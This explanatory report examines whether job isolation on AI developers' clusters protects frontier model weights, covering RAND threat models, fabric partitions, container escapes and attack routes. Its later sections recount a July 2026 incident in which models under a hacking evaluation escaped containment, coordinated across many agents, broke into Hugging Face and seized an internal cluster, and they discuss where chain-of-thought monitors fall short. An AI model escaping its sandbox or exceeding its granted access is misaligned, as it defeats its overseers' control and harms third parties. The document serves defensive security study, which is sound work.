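# Whether isolating jobs inside an AI developer's own cluster protects frontier model weights

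## What does it mean to isolate jobs inside one developer's cluster?

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that training adjusts until the model does its tasks well. They are ordinary data, so anyone who copies them can run the model on other hardware, outside the developer's control. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) ranks unreleased weights above every other asset in the company's research systems.

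Developers of the most capable ("frontier") models keep the weights on clusters, large groups of servers joined by a fast network, where many teams run programs at the same time. One run of a program is a job. A job may train a new model, try out an idea on a small one, evaluate a finished model or answer requests from the company's own staff. Only some jobs hold frontier weights. Job isolation means controls that stop one job from reaching another's memory, network traffic, files or credentials, so that an intruder who takes over a minor experiment does not also get the weights.

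Cloud providers have long isolated customers from one another, but isolation between a single company's jobs is less mature. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company now requires stronger sandboxes for jobs that run untrusted or model-written code, and that it has removed shared services that might be vulnerable. OpenAI made these changes after its own models broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets.

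### The life of a training job

Suppose a researcher wants to train a model on 64 hosts. A host is a server with its own processor and operating system, plus several accelerators, the chips (mostly GPUs) that do the arithmetic. The researcher submits the job to a scheduler. On supercomputers this is often Slurm, though OpenAI described using Kubernetes, which comes from cloud computing. The scheduler is part of the control plane, the systems that assign machines, set network boundaries and issue credentials.

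When enough hosts are free, the scheduler assigns them to the job and can run a preparation script before the job's code starts. That script can do much of the isolation work. NVIDIA's manual page *UFM SLURM Integration* describes a preparation script that adds the job's hosts to a network partition and a second script that removes them when the job ends.

The job also needs an identity. In Slurm, it usually runs under the researcher's user account, while Kubernetes can give it a service account with a defined role. File stores, secrets stores and other shared services check the job's requests against that identity. OpenAI described role-based rules that let only authorised workloads and users fetch a given secret. It also said that access to storage containing weights required approval from several people and expired after a set period.

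The job then loads its data, and perhaps the weights of an earlier model, and starts to train. The cloud provider Oracle distinguishes three networks in a GPU cluster: a front-end network to storage, other services and sometimes the internet; a back-end network between hosts; and a very fast interconnect between accelerators, inside one host or across a few. The back-end network is the fabric. Large models do not fit on one accelerator, so each accelerator holds a piece of the weights or works on a share of the data, and the accelerators exchange intermediate results over the fabric at every training step.

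The job periodically saves the weights to storage as a checkpoint, so that a crash erases hours of work rather than weeks. By then the weights have been held in accelerator memory on many hosts, sent over at least one network, and written to files that remain after the job ends.

A job's data can also remain in memory after the job ends. *HPC with Enhanced User Separation* (Prout, Reuther and colleagues, 2024) describes how MIT Lincoln Laboratory separates the users of its shared supercomputers. According to the paper, GPUs do not clear their memory between jobs, so the previous user's data stays there until something overwrites it. The laboratory therefore clears each GPU's memory in the script that runs after a job.

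### Traffic that skips the operating system

On an ordinary network, a program passes its data to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel splits the data into packets, applies the firewall's rules and sends them. The receiving kernel does the same in reverse. This work takes processor time, and training jobs exchange so much data that the overhead would slow them down too much.

Remote direct memory access (RDMA) lets one host move data straight into another host's memory, either the processor's or the accelerator's, without passing each transfer through the kernel. *Noisy Neighbor* (2025), a paper on attacks against shared RDMA cards, describes the set-up. The program first creates a queue pair, which serves as its end of a connection, and then registers a region of its memory with the network card. From then on, the card can access that region without the processor. *MTRDMA*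 (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adds that the set-up still passes through the kernel but the transfers do not, which matters for security. The program writes to a register on the card, and the card moves the data without a system call.

So these packets bypass any firewall in the host's kernel. *Multi-tenant Kubernetes Use Cases for AI, Secure Computing and Data Services* (Watson, Kawafi and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem on Isambard-AI, a British national supercomputer. Kubernetes network policies restrict which programs may talk to each other, but they apply to ordinary internet-protocol traffic, not to RDMA. Without extra work, containers (lightweight packages for running programs) on the same host shared its RDMA devices, and the fabric could not tell their traffic apart.

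Lincoln Laboratory partly solved this problem with a firewall that permits a connection if the same user owns the programs at both ends, or if they belong to an approved group. Most RDMA software first opens an ordinary connection to arrange the transfer, and the firewall checks that connection. But InfiniBand, the most common specialised fabric, has its own connection manager, and Prout and colleagues concede that the firewall does not check programs that use it directly.

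Even on a shared fabric, the target's network card requires a memory key for remote access, and the two ends must agree on that key beforehand, according to NVIDIA's InfiniBand security guide. A hostile job on the same fabric would need either the key for a registered region or a flaw in the card or the software, and fabric isolation prevents it from trying either route.

Much research on "RDMA isolation" is about preventing neighbours from slowing each other down, which is a different problem from protecting weights. In a test by Wang and colleagues, one user who opened 100 queue pairs cut another's throughput from 91.5 to 3.3 gigabits per second by filling the network card's small memory. This can slow a training run but reveals no weights, and they describe their remedy as resource containment, not a security boundary.

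### Four layers of separation

Operators can separate jobs at the host, on the fabric, in storage and through identity.

Separation at the host stops one job from reading another's memory or interfering with its processes on the same machine. The simplest way to do this is not to share the machine. Lincoln Laboratory gives whole hosts to one user at a time, hides each user's processes from the others and lets people log in only to hosts where they have a job running. When jobs do share a host, containers are a fairly weak barrier between them because they share a kernel. Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt (2026), in *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security*, tested clusters from 25 companies that rent out GPUs. On several, they broke out of a container and gained root (full administrator) access to the virtual machine around it, leaving only that virtual machine between them and the physical host. One flaw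 that was still exploitable had been public since 2025. For some riskier tasks, OpenAI adds gVisor, a sandbox that further isolates containers.

Fabric isolation limits which machines can exchange traffic over the fabric. It stops a compromised host in one job from opening RDMA connections to another job's hosts or probing the software listening on them for weaknesses. It does not restrict traffic on the front-end network, so two jobs that cannot communicate over the fabric may still mount the same file store.

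Storage controls prevent a job from reading or overwriting another job's checkpoints. On a normal Linux system, a file's owner can make it accessible to every user. Lincoln Laboratory goes further than most by patching the kernel so that ordinary users can't do this and can share files only through approved project groups. The patch is meant to prevent carelessness as much as malice, which is sensible because anyone on the cluster could read a carelessly shared checkpoint without having to attack the system.

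Identity limits what a job may access and what a thief can do with its credentials. Storage isolation also depends on identity, because a file store will normally open a file when it receives valid credentials. If an experiment and a frontier training run use the same account, file permissions do not separate them, however carefully the fabric is set up.

### Partition keys and their Ethernet counterparts

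InfiniBand divides a network into partitions. A central controller, the subnet manager, gives every network card a table of the partitions it belongs to, so whoever controls the subnet manager controls the partitions. Each packet carries a 16-bit partition key, and the receiving card drops the packet if the key does not match its table. The switch connected to the card can make the same check. Programs cannot invent a key, because they can only point to an entry in their card's table.

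Fifteen of the bits identify the partition. The remaining bit marks the host as a full or a limited member, and two limited members cannot communicate with each other. If a shared server is a full member and the jobs' hosts are limited members, every job can reach the server, but the jobs cannot reach each other through that partition. Oracle sets up the default partition this way, so that customers' machines can reach only the subnet manager through it.

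The Slurm scripts that NVIDIA documents can give each job its own partition by deriving a new key from the job's number, but this is optional. By default, the scripts use one fixed key for all jobs. If the administrator has not chosen that key, they use the management partition, to which every host on the fabric belongs. An operator could complete the installation with the defaults and have no fabric isolation between jobs.

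Such mistakes happen even where customers pay for separation. At one provider, Nanos and colleagues could list 532 names and endpoints on the fabric, including other customers', because the default partition was still active alongside their own. At another, they could see 80 machines on the fabric but could not connect their own four to each other.

An InfiniBand partition key is a label in the packet's header that controls access but does not encrypt data. NVIDIA writes in the security guide that InfiniBand keys "are not involved in cryptographic operations but rather serve as access tokens", and its blog post *InfiniBand Multilayered Security Protects Data Centers and AI Workloads* also states that the keys do not encrypt data. In a post promoting its one-click security profiles, however, NVIDIA incorrectly describes tenants on a shared fabric as "cryptographically and logically separated".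 A separate management key protects the tables used to enforce partitions. The lack of encryption hardly matters for an ordinary job with no special rights, because the hardware drops its stray packets anyway. It matters against someone who taps a cable or takes over a switch, because they can read the traffic.

The partitions also rely on the subnet manager recognising each network card by a 64-bit identifier. Oracle found that a user with root on the host can change this identifier, although the blog post calls it hard-coded and nearly impossible to fake. Oracle's fix was to give the subnet manager a full map of which card belongs at which switch port, and to shut any port that deviates from the map.

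The usual counterpart on Ethernet fabrics is VXLAN combined with EVPN. VXLAN wraps each packet in an outer packet with a network number, and EVPN controls which routes each group of machines can use. Cisco, a network equipment maker, says this separates tenants (customers or departments), but the network can't tell apart two jobs from the same tenant. Cisco wants switches to enforce a job number too, but describes this as a direction, not a product.

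Watson and colleagues got further on Isambard-AI, which uses HPE's Slingshot fabric. They gave each annotated job its own network number, which the switches enforce and code inside the container cannot change. To do this, they had to modify the network driver and two software libraries on hosts they had reserved for the purpose.

Ultra Ethernet, a newer industry standard, has job isolation built in. According to SemiAnalysis' *The New AI Networks*, each endpoint on a card belongs to one job and can exchange traffic only with endpoints that have the same job number. The Ultra Ethernet Consortium's *UE Specification 1.0.3 release notes* (2026) list the assignment of these numbers at the start of a job, and their authorisation, as parts of the standard. Semiconductor Engineering's *Ultra Ethernet Security (UET‑TSS) Tailored For AI And HPC* also describes an optional security layer meant to keep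 traffic confidential through encryption and to detect tampering. InfiniBand's partition keys are not designed to do either.

None of these partitions covers the third network, which connects the accelerators. On NVIDIA's GB200 and GB300 systems, a service called IMEX maps GPU memory from one server to another over that network. NVIDIA's *Slurm Workload Management* explains that operators can turn IMEX on for the whole system or job by job. A developer who partitions only the fabric could easily overlook IMEX.

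### Network cards with their own processor

An intruder with root on the host can turn off a firewall that runs there. A data processing unit, or DPU, is a network card with its own processor, memory and operating system. It can apply firewall and routing rules outside the host, and if it is configured correctly, those rules stay in force even after the host is compromised.

The difficulty is that isolation depends on how the hardware is configured. NVIDIA's *Modes of Operation* lists three settings for its BlueField cards. In the first, the card's own processor does not manage traffic, and the device works as a normal network card. Models sold as SuperNICs ship this way. DPU models ship in the second setting, where the processor is active but the host's administrator is trusted and can by default switch the card back to the first setting from the host's command line. Only the third setting,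 "zero trust", removes the host's control over the card, and the operator has to turn it on.

Nanos and colleagues found at least one rented machine on which the private link from the host to the DPU's processor was open. They also warn that reinstalling the host does not clean the DPU, so the next user can receive one that has been tampered with. A developer that moves hosts from experiments to frontier training would face the same problem, even though all the users work for it.

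### Customers and colleagues

Much of this technology was developed to separate unrelated users, such as two customers of a cloud provider. Because these customers don't need to share anything, the provider can give each its own accounts, storage and partition, and block all access between them without disrupting their work.

Researchers at an AI developer work on common code, train on the same datasets, start from one another's checkpoints and call the same administrators when something breaks. Lincoln Laboratory has strict rules on file sharing, but even it wrote a tool that lets support staff make popular datasets, software and AI models readable to all users. At a frontier developer, the model that most needs protection may be the one that many teams want to read, since evaluation jobs need access to the model they test and fine-tuning starts from existing weights.

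The products reflect the older division. InfiniBand's designers had in mind a system with many users inside what Oracle calls "a single trusted administrative domain". Of NVIDIA's three security profiles, the basic one is for sites with a single tenant, and the two for clouds include partition-based separation. A developer with a cluster to itself looks like a single tenant. It can still treat its own departments as tenants, which Cisco says some companies do for development, production and model evaluation, but then it has to decide where to set the boundaries and which jobs may cross them.

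Developers have good reasons not to draw too many boundaries between jobs. Drawing on experience at Google, Czapiński and Wolafka (2023) write in *Workload Security Rings* that weaker isolation is usually a good trade for trusted code, though some experiments will always run without the checks that make code trusted. OpenAI required both that weights be protected and that researchers have enough access to work productively. Job isolation inside one company therefore always has deliberate openings. For example, a package mirror that serves every team connects to both the experiments and the frontier training run, and an administrator's account may reach both.

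## Which routes to the weights does job isolation close?

Job isolation matters once an attacker controls something on the cluster. Suppose an attacker has slipped hostile code into a minor experiment that trains a small model and holds no frontier weights. The code runs under the job's identity, so it can open any file and contact any service that the job is allowed to. The attacker then has to reach a usable copy of the frontier weights and get it out of the company. Isolation blocks some of the ways to do this, but it doesn't stop thieves who never enter a job.

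### RAND's attackers and security levels

Most of the usual terms for these threats come from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by RAND, a US non-profit research organisation. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, mainly from AI companies, the security industry and government, and listed 38 attack vectors, which are methods that can bring a thief closer to a model's weights. They found evidence that most of these methods had been used against real digital systems, but relied on the experts' judgement for some newer ones.

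RAND also sorted attackers into five classes by the resources behind a single operation. A later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), reprints the definitions unchanged.

| Class | People and time | Budget, up to | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with some security expertise, for several days | $1,000 | Hobbyists |
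| 2 | One broadly capable person, for several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals, for several months; or an insider with fewer resources but real access | $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| 4 | 100 specialists, for a year, with a state's resources | $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups |
| 5 | 1,000 specialists, for years, with expertise well ahead of public knowledge | $1 billion | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations |

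Each class has a security level with the same number. A system at level 3, for instance, can probably stop criminal groups and insiders. The levels are cumulative. RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve level 5.

Job isolation starts to matter at RAND's level 3. The level 2 threat model excludes insiders. At level 3, RAND tells defenders to assume that attackers have unexpected access, because they work for the company, know of unpublished flaws or have studied the system for longer than its developers did. A defender at that level therefore has to plan for an intruder who is already inside a job.

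Boundaries between jobs probably give less protection against the strongest attackers. RAND points out that an attacker with 50 zero-days (flaws the software's maker does not yet know about) is a very different problem from an attacker with two. Crossing from one job to another may require another zero-day or another stolen credential. An attacker with two zero-days could run out before reaching the weights, but one with 50 probably wouldn't.

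The classes are defined by people, time and money, so it is hard to say which class fits an AI model that breaks into systems itself, as OpenAI's models did at Hugging Face.

### Attack vectors inside and outside the cluster

None of the 38 vectors is specific to the fabric. The closest match to lateral movement is the one RAND calls "expanding illegitimate access". Its examples include the attack on the Sands Hotel, where intruders broke into a poorly protected test server, extracted a senior systems engineer's credentials and used them to compromise the rest of the network. At an AI developer, a minor experiment could be a similar entry point. But the Sands intruders used valid credentials, so a network boundary would have stopped them only if it also blocked the engineer's account.

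Several vectors that RAND files under other headings can also take an attacker from one job to another:

- **Flaws in machine-learning software and hardware.** In January 2024 researchers revealed LeftoverLocals, a flaw that let one process read another's GPU memory on the same system. That memory might hold weights.
- **Forgotten copies.** RAND mentions checkpoints left over from training, and copies that a researcher meant to keep only for a while.
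- **Privilege escalation.** An intruder who gains root on a host can switch off its firewall and, as Oracle found, change the identifier of its network card.
- **Eavesdropping.** RAND includes the capture of weights in transit, which is a real possibility on a fabric that does not encrypt its traffic.

Phishing, malicious packages and prompts that trick a model into running code are other ways for an attacker to get into the first job. Isolation matters only after the attacker is in.

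The remaining routes mostly bypass the boundaries between jobs. Model extraction and distillation learn from a model's answers to many queries, which an outsider can send through the public interface. A burglar who steals a server doesn't need to go through the cluster's network, and neither does a bribed employee who already has permission to copy the weights. A bribed employee without that permission might still need to move through the cluster.

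RAND concludes that different attack vectors can often serve as "independent paths" to the weights, and that spending on one category does not make up for gaps in another. Job isolation therefore does not compensate for weak physical security at the data centre.

RAND's experts rated the feasibility of each attack vector from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker. They did not count an attack as a success if it only let someone run code on a random company device with no useful permissions, unless that brought the attacker closer to the weights. The purpose of job isolation is to make a compromised experiment as useless to the attacker as that random device.

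RAND's measures for protecting weights start with the weights themselves rather than with the jobs on the cluster. The 2024 report considers five environments that need protection. One is a research environment, which mainly covers work on large trained models, not experiments on smaller ones. At level 3, developers keep weights in a few centrally managed places, on machines that don't run anything less secure. At level 4, the weights sit in a physically separate set-up with a defined list of connections to the outside. At level 5, every copy is either on a completely isolated network or inside specialised hardware that can run and fine-tune the model but cannot output the weights. RAND's online guide, *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, has a similar emphasis, with six controls for the weights of deployed models that cover access rights, storage on servers and encryption.

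These measures separate the weights from everything else, but they don't necessarily separate one job from another. RAND allows the protected set-up at level 4 to be anything from a single device to a whole data centre. If a developer sets the boundary around the whole data centre, experiments and frontier training may both run inside it, on different machines but the same network fabric, with only job isolation separating them.

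### What changed in 2026

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the framework to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind AI models. These are harder to contain than weights because they exist in code, documents, conversations and people's heads. The report lists 44 attack vectors and describes six as new and 38 as inherited. The 2024 table also has 38 vectors, but it does not include eight of those the report describes as inherited. One of the eight is an attack that spreads wirelessly between nearby devices.

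The 2026 report also renamed the weight security levels WSL1 to WSL5. A parallel set for insights runs from ISL1 to ISL5. A developer can choose different levels for weights and insights.

For job isolation, the important change is the emphasis on compartments. Under the report's ISL3, developers should create zones within networks that hold insights, with limits on lateral movement and a few crossing points where they can monitor traffic, both between machines inside the network and in and out of it. At ISL4, the operating system or the software that runs virtual machines enforces the compartments, so even a privileged user in one can't read files or attach a debugger in another. The compartments should also share as few resources as possible.

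The network segmentation in ISL3 is close to job isolation, although its purpose is to protect ideas. Experiment code usually contains the techniques to be protected, so a developer that reached ISL3 would have a reason to segment its research network even if no weights were on it. Segmentation would also help protect the weights. But the report's example of a reasonable mix is WSL4 for weights and ISL2 for insights, which does not include the ISL3 segmentation.

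### Reaching a copy and getting it out

A thief has to reach a copy of the weights and then get it out, and different controls affect each step.

From level 2 upwards, RAND expects developers to encrypt stored weights and keep the keys in a key management system, so a thief who copies the file also needs the key. The thief could instead read the weights where a job is using them. Without special hardware protection, a training job needs the weights unencrypted in memory, so the hosts of a running job are an attractive target.

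A copy of the weights is hard to get out mainly because of its size. Frontier weights run to terabytes, which RAND expects to make theft easier to notice or prevent. RAND also reports that many people consider it infeasible to leak full weights through a side channel, such as a chip's power consumption or electromagnetic emissions, because so little data gets through. But a decryption key is tiny by comparison, and attackers have extracted keys this way.

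Job isolation mostly affects the first step, but it can help with the second. Suppose the frontier training hosts have no route to the internet, while the experiments can download packages from outside. An intruder in the training job could write the weights to a shared directory and have a compromised experiment upload them. To prevent this, the storage rules must stop the frontier job from writing anywhere experiments can read. Rules that only stop experiments from opening the frontier job's checkpoints would not prevent the upload.

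An egress limit, a cap on how much data can leave a boundary in a given time, works only on the second step. One of RAND's level 3 options lets researchers run any code on the weights inside an environment that releases less than 1 percent of the weights' size per year. At level 4, hardware enforces a single cap across all of the protected set-up's network connections. A cap slows an attacker who has reached the weights by any route, provided it covers every exit. It does not stop the attacker from sending out a password or an access token, which they can use to return by another route.

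### Five routes

The table below matches the four layers of separation (host, fabric, storage and identity) to the routes an attacker might take. RAND does not match its vectors to these layers, so the matches are inferences from how each layer works. The first four routes start from the compromised experiment, which shares its hosts with no other job. The last route does not require the attacker to compromise a job.

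| Route | What the attacker does | Which layer blocks it | When the block fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over the fabric to a host that holds weights | Opens an RDMA connection to the host, or attacks software listening there | Fabric | Both jobs are in the same partition, or the attacker controls the subnet manager |
| Through storage, with the job's own access | Opens a checkpoint that the job's account can read | Storage, which relies on identity | Both jobs use one account, or someone left a copy in an open directory |
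| Through a shared service | Takes over a service that frontier jobs also use, or gets it to fetch something on the attacker's behalf | No layer fully; identity limits what the service should give each job | The service has a flaw, or has wider rights than the people using it |
| Through the control plane | Starts a job that may read the weights, or moves its own hosts into another partition | Identity; host separation helps by protecting credentials kept on the machine | The attacker has an administrator's credentials |
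| Through physical access or a staff laptop | Removes a drive or taps a cable; or works through a researcher's logged-in session | No layer for physical access; identity limits a laptop to its owner's rights | The laptop's owner may read the weights |

Fabric isolation fully blocks only one of the five routes, though it blocks that route more directly than any other layer does. A developer that has partitioned its fabric perfectly still has to consider the other four. The storage route may be the easiest of these, because it needs no exploit if the experiment's account already has permission to read a checkpoint.

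If jobs share a host, an attacker can break out of a container, or use a flaw like LeftoverLocals, and read another job's memory directly. This route is shorter than any in the table. Only running the jobs on separate hosts helps against it, because the traffic never reaches the network fabric.

Shared services are hard to isolate because jobs can't run without them, so the isolation deliberately allows that traffic. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a version of this problem with AI coding assistants. An assistant that can read a company's entire codebase may show people code from repositories they aren't allowed to open. An internal tool that loads any checkpoint by name would have the same weakness if it checked its own permissions instead of the requesting job's.

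The control plane configures the layers that are supposed to stop the attacker, so an ordinary job should have no rights over it. The experts RAND interviewed also warned about "break glass" accounts, which can bypass many defences at once. These accounts give certain people emergency access to sensitive material, sometimes including all the relevant encryption keys.

The host, fabric, storage and identity layers of job isolation do not count as four independent security layers under RAND's definition. RAND asks for two independent layers at level 3, four at level 4 and eight at level 5, and each should hold even if all the others have failed completely. Storage rules give little protection once the attacker has a valid identity, and the control plane can undo most of the separation. The layers also tend to guard different routes, so an attacker who finds an open directory does not need to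 defeat the fabric as well.

### A calculation with three routes

Some invented numbers show how the routes combine. Suppose that an attacker in the experiment has a 0.10 chance of reaching the weights over the fabric, 0.15 through storage and 0.10 through a shared service. Suppose also that the routes are independent, so that success or failure on one says nothing about the others. The attacker fails only if all three routes fail, so the chance that at least one succeeds is:

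1 − (0.90 × 0.85 × 0.90) = 0.31

The developer now has a choice of what to fix:

| What the developer does | Fabric | Storage | Shared service | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| Isolates the fabric | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| Isolates storage | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Isolates both | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.12 |

Isolating the fabric removes nine-tenths of the risk on that route but less than a quarter of the total risk. Storage is the better one to fix first here because it was the weaker point. After both fixes, most of the remaining risk comes from the shared service, and even perfect isolation of fabric and storage would leave the total at 0.10. A stolen administrator's credential would add another route that neither fix closes.

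Isolating the fabric helps only in cases where the attacker would have failed on every other route, so its value depends on how open those routes are. With the numbers above, it lowers the total by 0.07, or by 0.08 if the developer has already isolated storage. But if nearly everyone on the cluster can read the checkpoints, so that the storage route has a 0.90 chance of success, the same work only lowers the total from 0.92 to 0.91, which is hardly worth the engineers' time. A developer in that position should fix its file permissions first.

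All these figures are chances that an attacker reaches a copy of the weights. To steal the weights, the attacker must also get the copy out. If the chance of getting it out is one half on every route, the first total falls from 0.31 to 0.16.

The assumption of independence is probably wrong, because a skilled attacker is likely to be good at several routes and a careless developer is likely to have left several open. When RAND calls attack vectors independent paths, it means that a thief can use one without the others, not that their chances of success are statistically independent. At one extreme, anyone who could succeed over the fabric or through the shared service could also succeed through storage. The total chance of success is then 0.15, the chance for storage alone, and isolating the fabric does not reduce it. At the other extreme, no two routes ever succeed together, so the total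 is 0.35 and isolating the fabric lowers it to 0.26. With the same three starting figures, isolating the fabric could therefore reduce the total by anywhere from zero to nine percentage points, depending on how much the routes overlap.

The calculation also assumes that the attacker doesn't react. An intruder who finds the fabric closed will probably spend the time on another route. If that extra effort raised the chance of success through the shared service from 0.10 to 0.15, isolating the fabric would lower the total only to 0.28 instead of 0.24, and more than half of the benefit would be lost.

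## Does job isolation contain compromised experiment code?

Hostile code in an experiment starts with the job's own access rights, so containers and virtual machines matter only when the attacker wants access the job doesn't already have.

### What the code holds at the start

Compromised code usually gains the most from the identity its job runs under. If the job runs under the researcher's own account, the code can open any checkpoint the researcher can, including those from other projects. With a service account made for that one job, it could open far less.

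The job also has directories mounted. An experiment on a small model needs a dataset, its code and somewhere to write results, but mounting the whole shared file system is less work for the operator. Configuration files may also hold tokens for other systems, and a single file can expose many credentials. Dubach reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, its controls refused 84 operations on its credential and key stores, but the models still read one secret object that contained 136 keys.

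If the experiment trains on several hosts, it also belongs to a fabric partition. With the default settings of NVIDIA's Slurm scripts, all jobs share the same partition.

Shared services accept requests from the hostile code because it runs inside a legitimate job. Until July 2026, many jobs in OpenAI's research environment used the same credential for the package mirror. Sharing a credential makes it hard to distinguish a hostile job from a harmless one at the mirror, and revoking the credential cuts off every job that uses it.

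A developer can reduce all of this without building a stronger barrier. An experiment with its own account, its own partition and one read-only dataset gives an intruder very little to exploit, even if its container is weak.

### Containers, virtual machines and whole hosts

A container shares the host's kernel, so a flaw in the kernel, or in the privileged software that sets up the container, can give an attacker root on the host. A small virtual machine, or microVM, has its own kernel, which is separated from the real hardware by a hypervisor, the program that runs virtual machines. The hypervisor exposes much less to attack than a full kernel does. On a dedicated host, an attacker who breaks out finds nobody else's job on the machine, but breaking out is no harder.

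| Arrangement | What the attacker has to break | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| Container on a shared host | The host's kernel, or the privileged software that sets up containers | The memory and files of every job on the host, and the host's own credentials |
| Small virtual machine on a shared host | The hypervisor, usually after the virtual machine's own kernel | The same; breaking only the virtual machine's kernel exposes no other job |
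| Container on a dedicated host | As for any container | The host's credentials and control of its network card, but no other job's memory |
| Small virtual machine on a dedicated host | As for any virtual machine | The same as from a container on a dedicated host |

Root access to a dedicated host is still a problem, because the attacker might leave something behind that compromises the next job, which could be a frontier training run.

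Containers are weaker still for jobs that use accelerators, because the container needs a connection to the chips. NVIDIA's Container Toolkit sets up that connection on its hardware, and part of the toolkit runs with high privileges on the host. In *NVIDIAScape*, the cloud security company Wiz described a flaw in the toolkit that let a malicious container gain root on the host. The flaw scored 9.0 out of 10 for severity and affected every version up to 1.17.7, though versions before 1.17.5 were vulnerable only in one mode. It also affected NVIDIA's GPU Operator, which manages GPU containers on Kubernetes. Wiz estimated that about 37 percent of cloud environments were vulnerable, according to Çıtak (2025). NVIDIA's advisory, quoted in The Hacker News (2025), listed data tampering and information disclosure among the possible consequences.

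Wiz had disclosed a similar flaw in the same toolkit in 2024, and it also allowed a full takeover of the host. Wiz reported the newer flaw to NVIDIA on 17 May 2025, and NVIDIA published its security bulletin 59 days later, on 15 July. Wiz demonstrated the escape but did not report any attacks that used it.

Hosts that were not exposed to the internet were also at risk. Wiz pointed out that an attacker only had to get a container image onto the host, for example by tricking a developer or through any system that lets users load images of their choice. Research clusters usually let users do this. If the host also ran a job with frontier weights, the attacker could have used root access to read them from memory.

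Wiz concludes that containers "are not a strong security barrier" and that operators should add at least one strong barrier, such as virtualisation. Wiz sells cloud security, but its advice is consistent with the container escapes that Nanos and colleagues achieved on rented clusters.

Virtual machines fail too, though probably less often. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (October 2026) lists escapes from hardened virtual machines among the findings of the company's AI red team.

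### Training frameworks that trust their network

Some intruders don't have to break out of a job's isolation, because the cluster accepts jobs from them directly. For years Ray, a popular framework for spreading Python programs over many machines, accepted work from anyone who could reach it over the network. Its developers regarded this as a design choice and told users to run it only on networks they trusted, but many users didn't. In March 2024 the security company Oligo reported that attackers had spent months taking over Ray clusters that were open to the internet. The attackers used the machines to mine cryptocurrency and found credentials there for databases and cloud accounts.

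A frontier developer is unlikely to open a training cluster to the whole internet, but a framework inside the cluster may still be open to every other job there. A compromised experiment could then submit work to the framework, and that work would run with the identity of the job that owns the framework. A stronger container around the experiment would not help, because the container allows the connection. The developer has to block the connection on the network or make the framework check who sent each request.

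### The July 2026 incident at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. The evaluation jobs ran in separate containers without direct internet access, but the models got out through a shared service and broke into Hugging Face. By 19 July they also had administrator control of a cluster in OpenAI's own research environment.

Nobody had planted hostile code in these jobs, but the models were in the same position as an attacker because they could run commands inside a job that was supposed to be contained. They were also unusually persistent. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that outside investigators counted 1,200 agents (running copies of the models) that exchanged 70,000 messages, and that 700 of them joined the attack. Few human intruders could put that much effort into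 escaping from an experiment, so the incident tested isolation harder than most break-ins would.

OpenAI does not say in its technical report whether the models reached the weights of any frontier model, and this omission is not evidence either way. It says that the activity had no impact on customer data, product functionality or availability, but that statement does not cover weights. It also says that the models read 956 secrets from a secrets store, but not whether any of those secrets could give access to storage that held weights.

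The type of cluster doesn't settle the matter either. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the cluster supported the company's virtual machine environments, where models carry out actions such as editing a file. A sandbox like this doesn't need a copy of the weights, since the model can run elsewhere and send it commands. But administrator control of the cluster, together with hundreds of secrets, gives access well beyond one sandbox.

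The incident is also weak evidence about whether anyone could have got weights out. The models pulled a 731-megabyte file into OpenAI's environment through the shared service, but one terabyte of weights would be almost 1,400 times as large and would have to move out of that environment.

The evidence is weakest for the most relevant event, the models' takeover of the cluster on 19 July. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, investigated the models' behaviour only from 7 to 13 July. The public account of 19 July is OpenAI's own, although the security company CrowdStrike helped to validate the key findings.

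### Why the early alerts did not stop it

OpenAI had three warnings before the alert that made it act. In late May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages through the shared service and reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about activity inside the research environment. Responders traced it to the hacking evaluation, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. Their mistake is understandable, because testing hacking skills always produces activity that somewhat resembles a real attack.

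The third warning came late on 4 July, when the shared service stopped working. The next day, responders found that the models had gained administrator control of it. The responders took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the flaw they had found and rebuilt the service. The leaders of the response did not yet understand that the models had been communicating across separate runs. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by the next day the models had internet access again.

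OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face on 11 July, two weeks after the June alert. On 17 July, after Hugging Face announced the breach, OpenAI asked as a customer whether its own data was affected, not yet knowing that its models were responsible.

These dates bear on a common argument for isolation, that it buys time even when it fails. The delay only helps if the defenders are quick enough:

time to notice + time to decide and act < time the attacker still needs

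In June, OpenAI had noticed the activity and still had two weeks to act, but staff decided to let the run continue. More delay would not have corrected that decision. Hugging Face had much less time, because the models went from running code in a single worker to having administrative access across several clusters in under 13 hours. A company that waits until the next working day to investigate alerts would miss an attack like that.

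The events of 19 July moved even faster. A monitoring tool raised the alert at 12:03 UTC. According to OpenAI's timeline, the models read the 956 secrets at 14:43 and gained root on a host at 15:59. Responders began to stop the evaluation at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert. Much of the damage to OpenAI's own cluster therefore happened after the company had been alerted.

OpenAI has since tightened its rules for the most severe alerts. Responders are now supposed to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If that rule had covered the alert on 19 July and staff had followed it, the evaluation would have stopped about two hours before the models read the secrets.

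OpenAI has also expanded its monitoring of chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. It says its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI already knew about the incident when it improved these monitors, so they should do well on it. They also work only if the intruder is a model that writes its plans where OpenAI can read them. If a person hides malicious code in a training script, there is no chain of thought to monitor, so defenders have to watch what the code does to the host and the network.

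### What OpenAI changed

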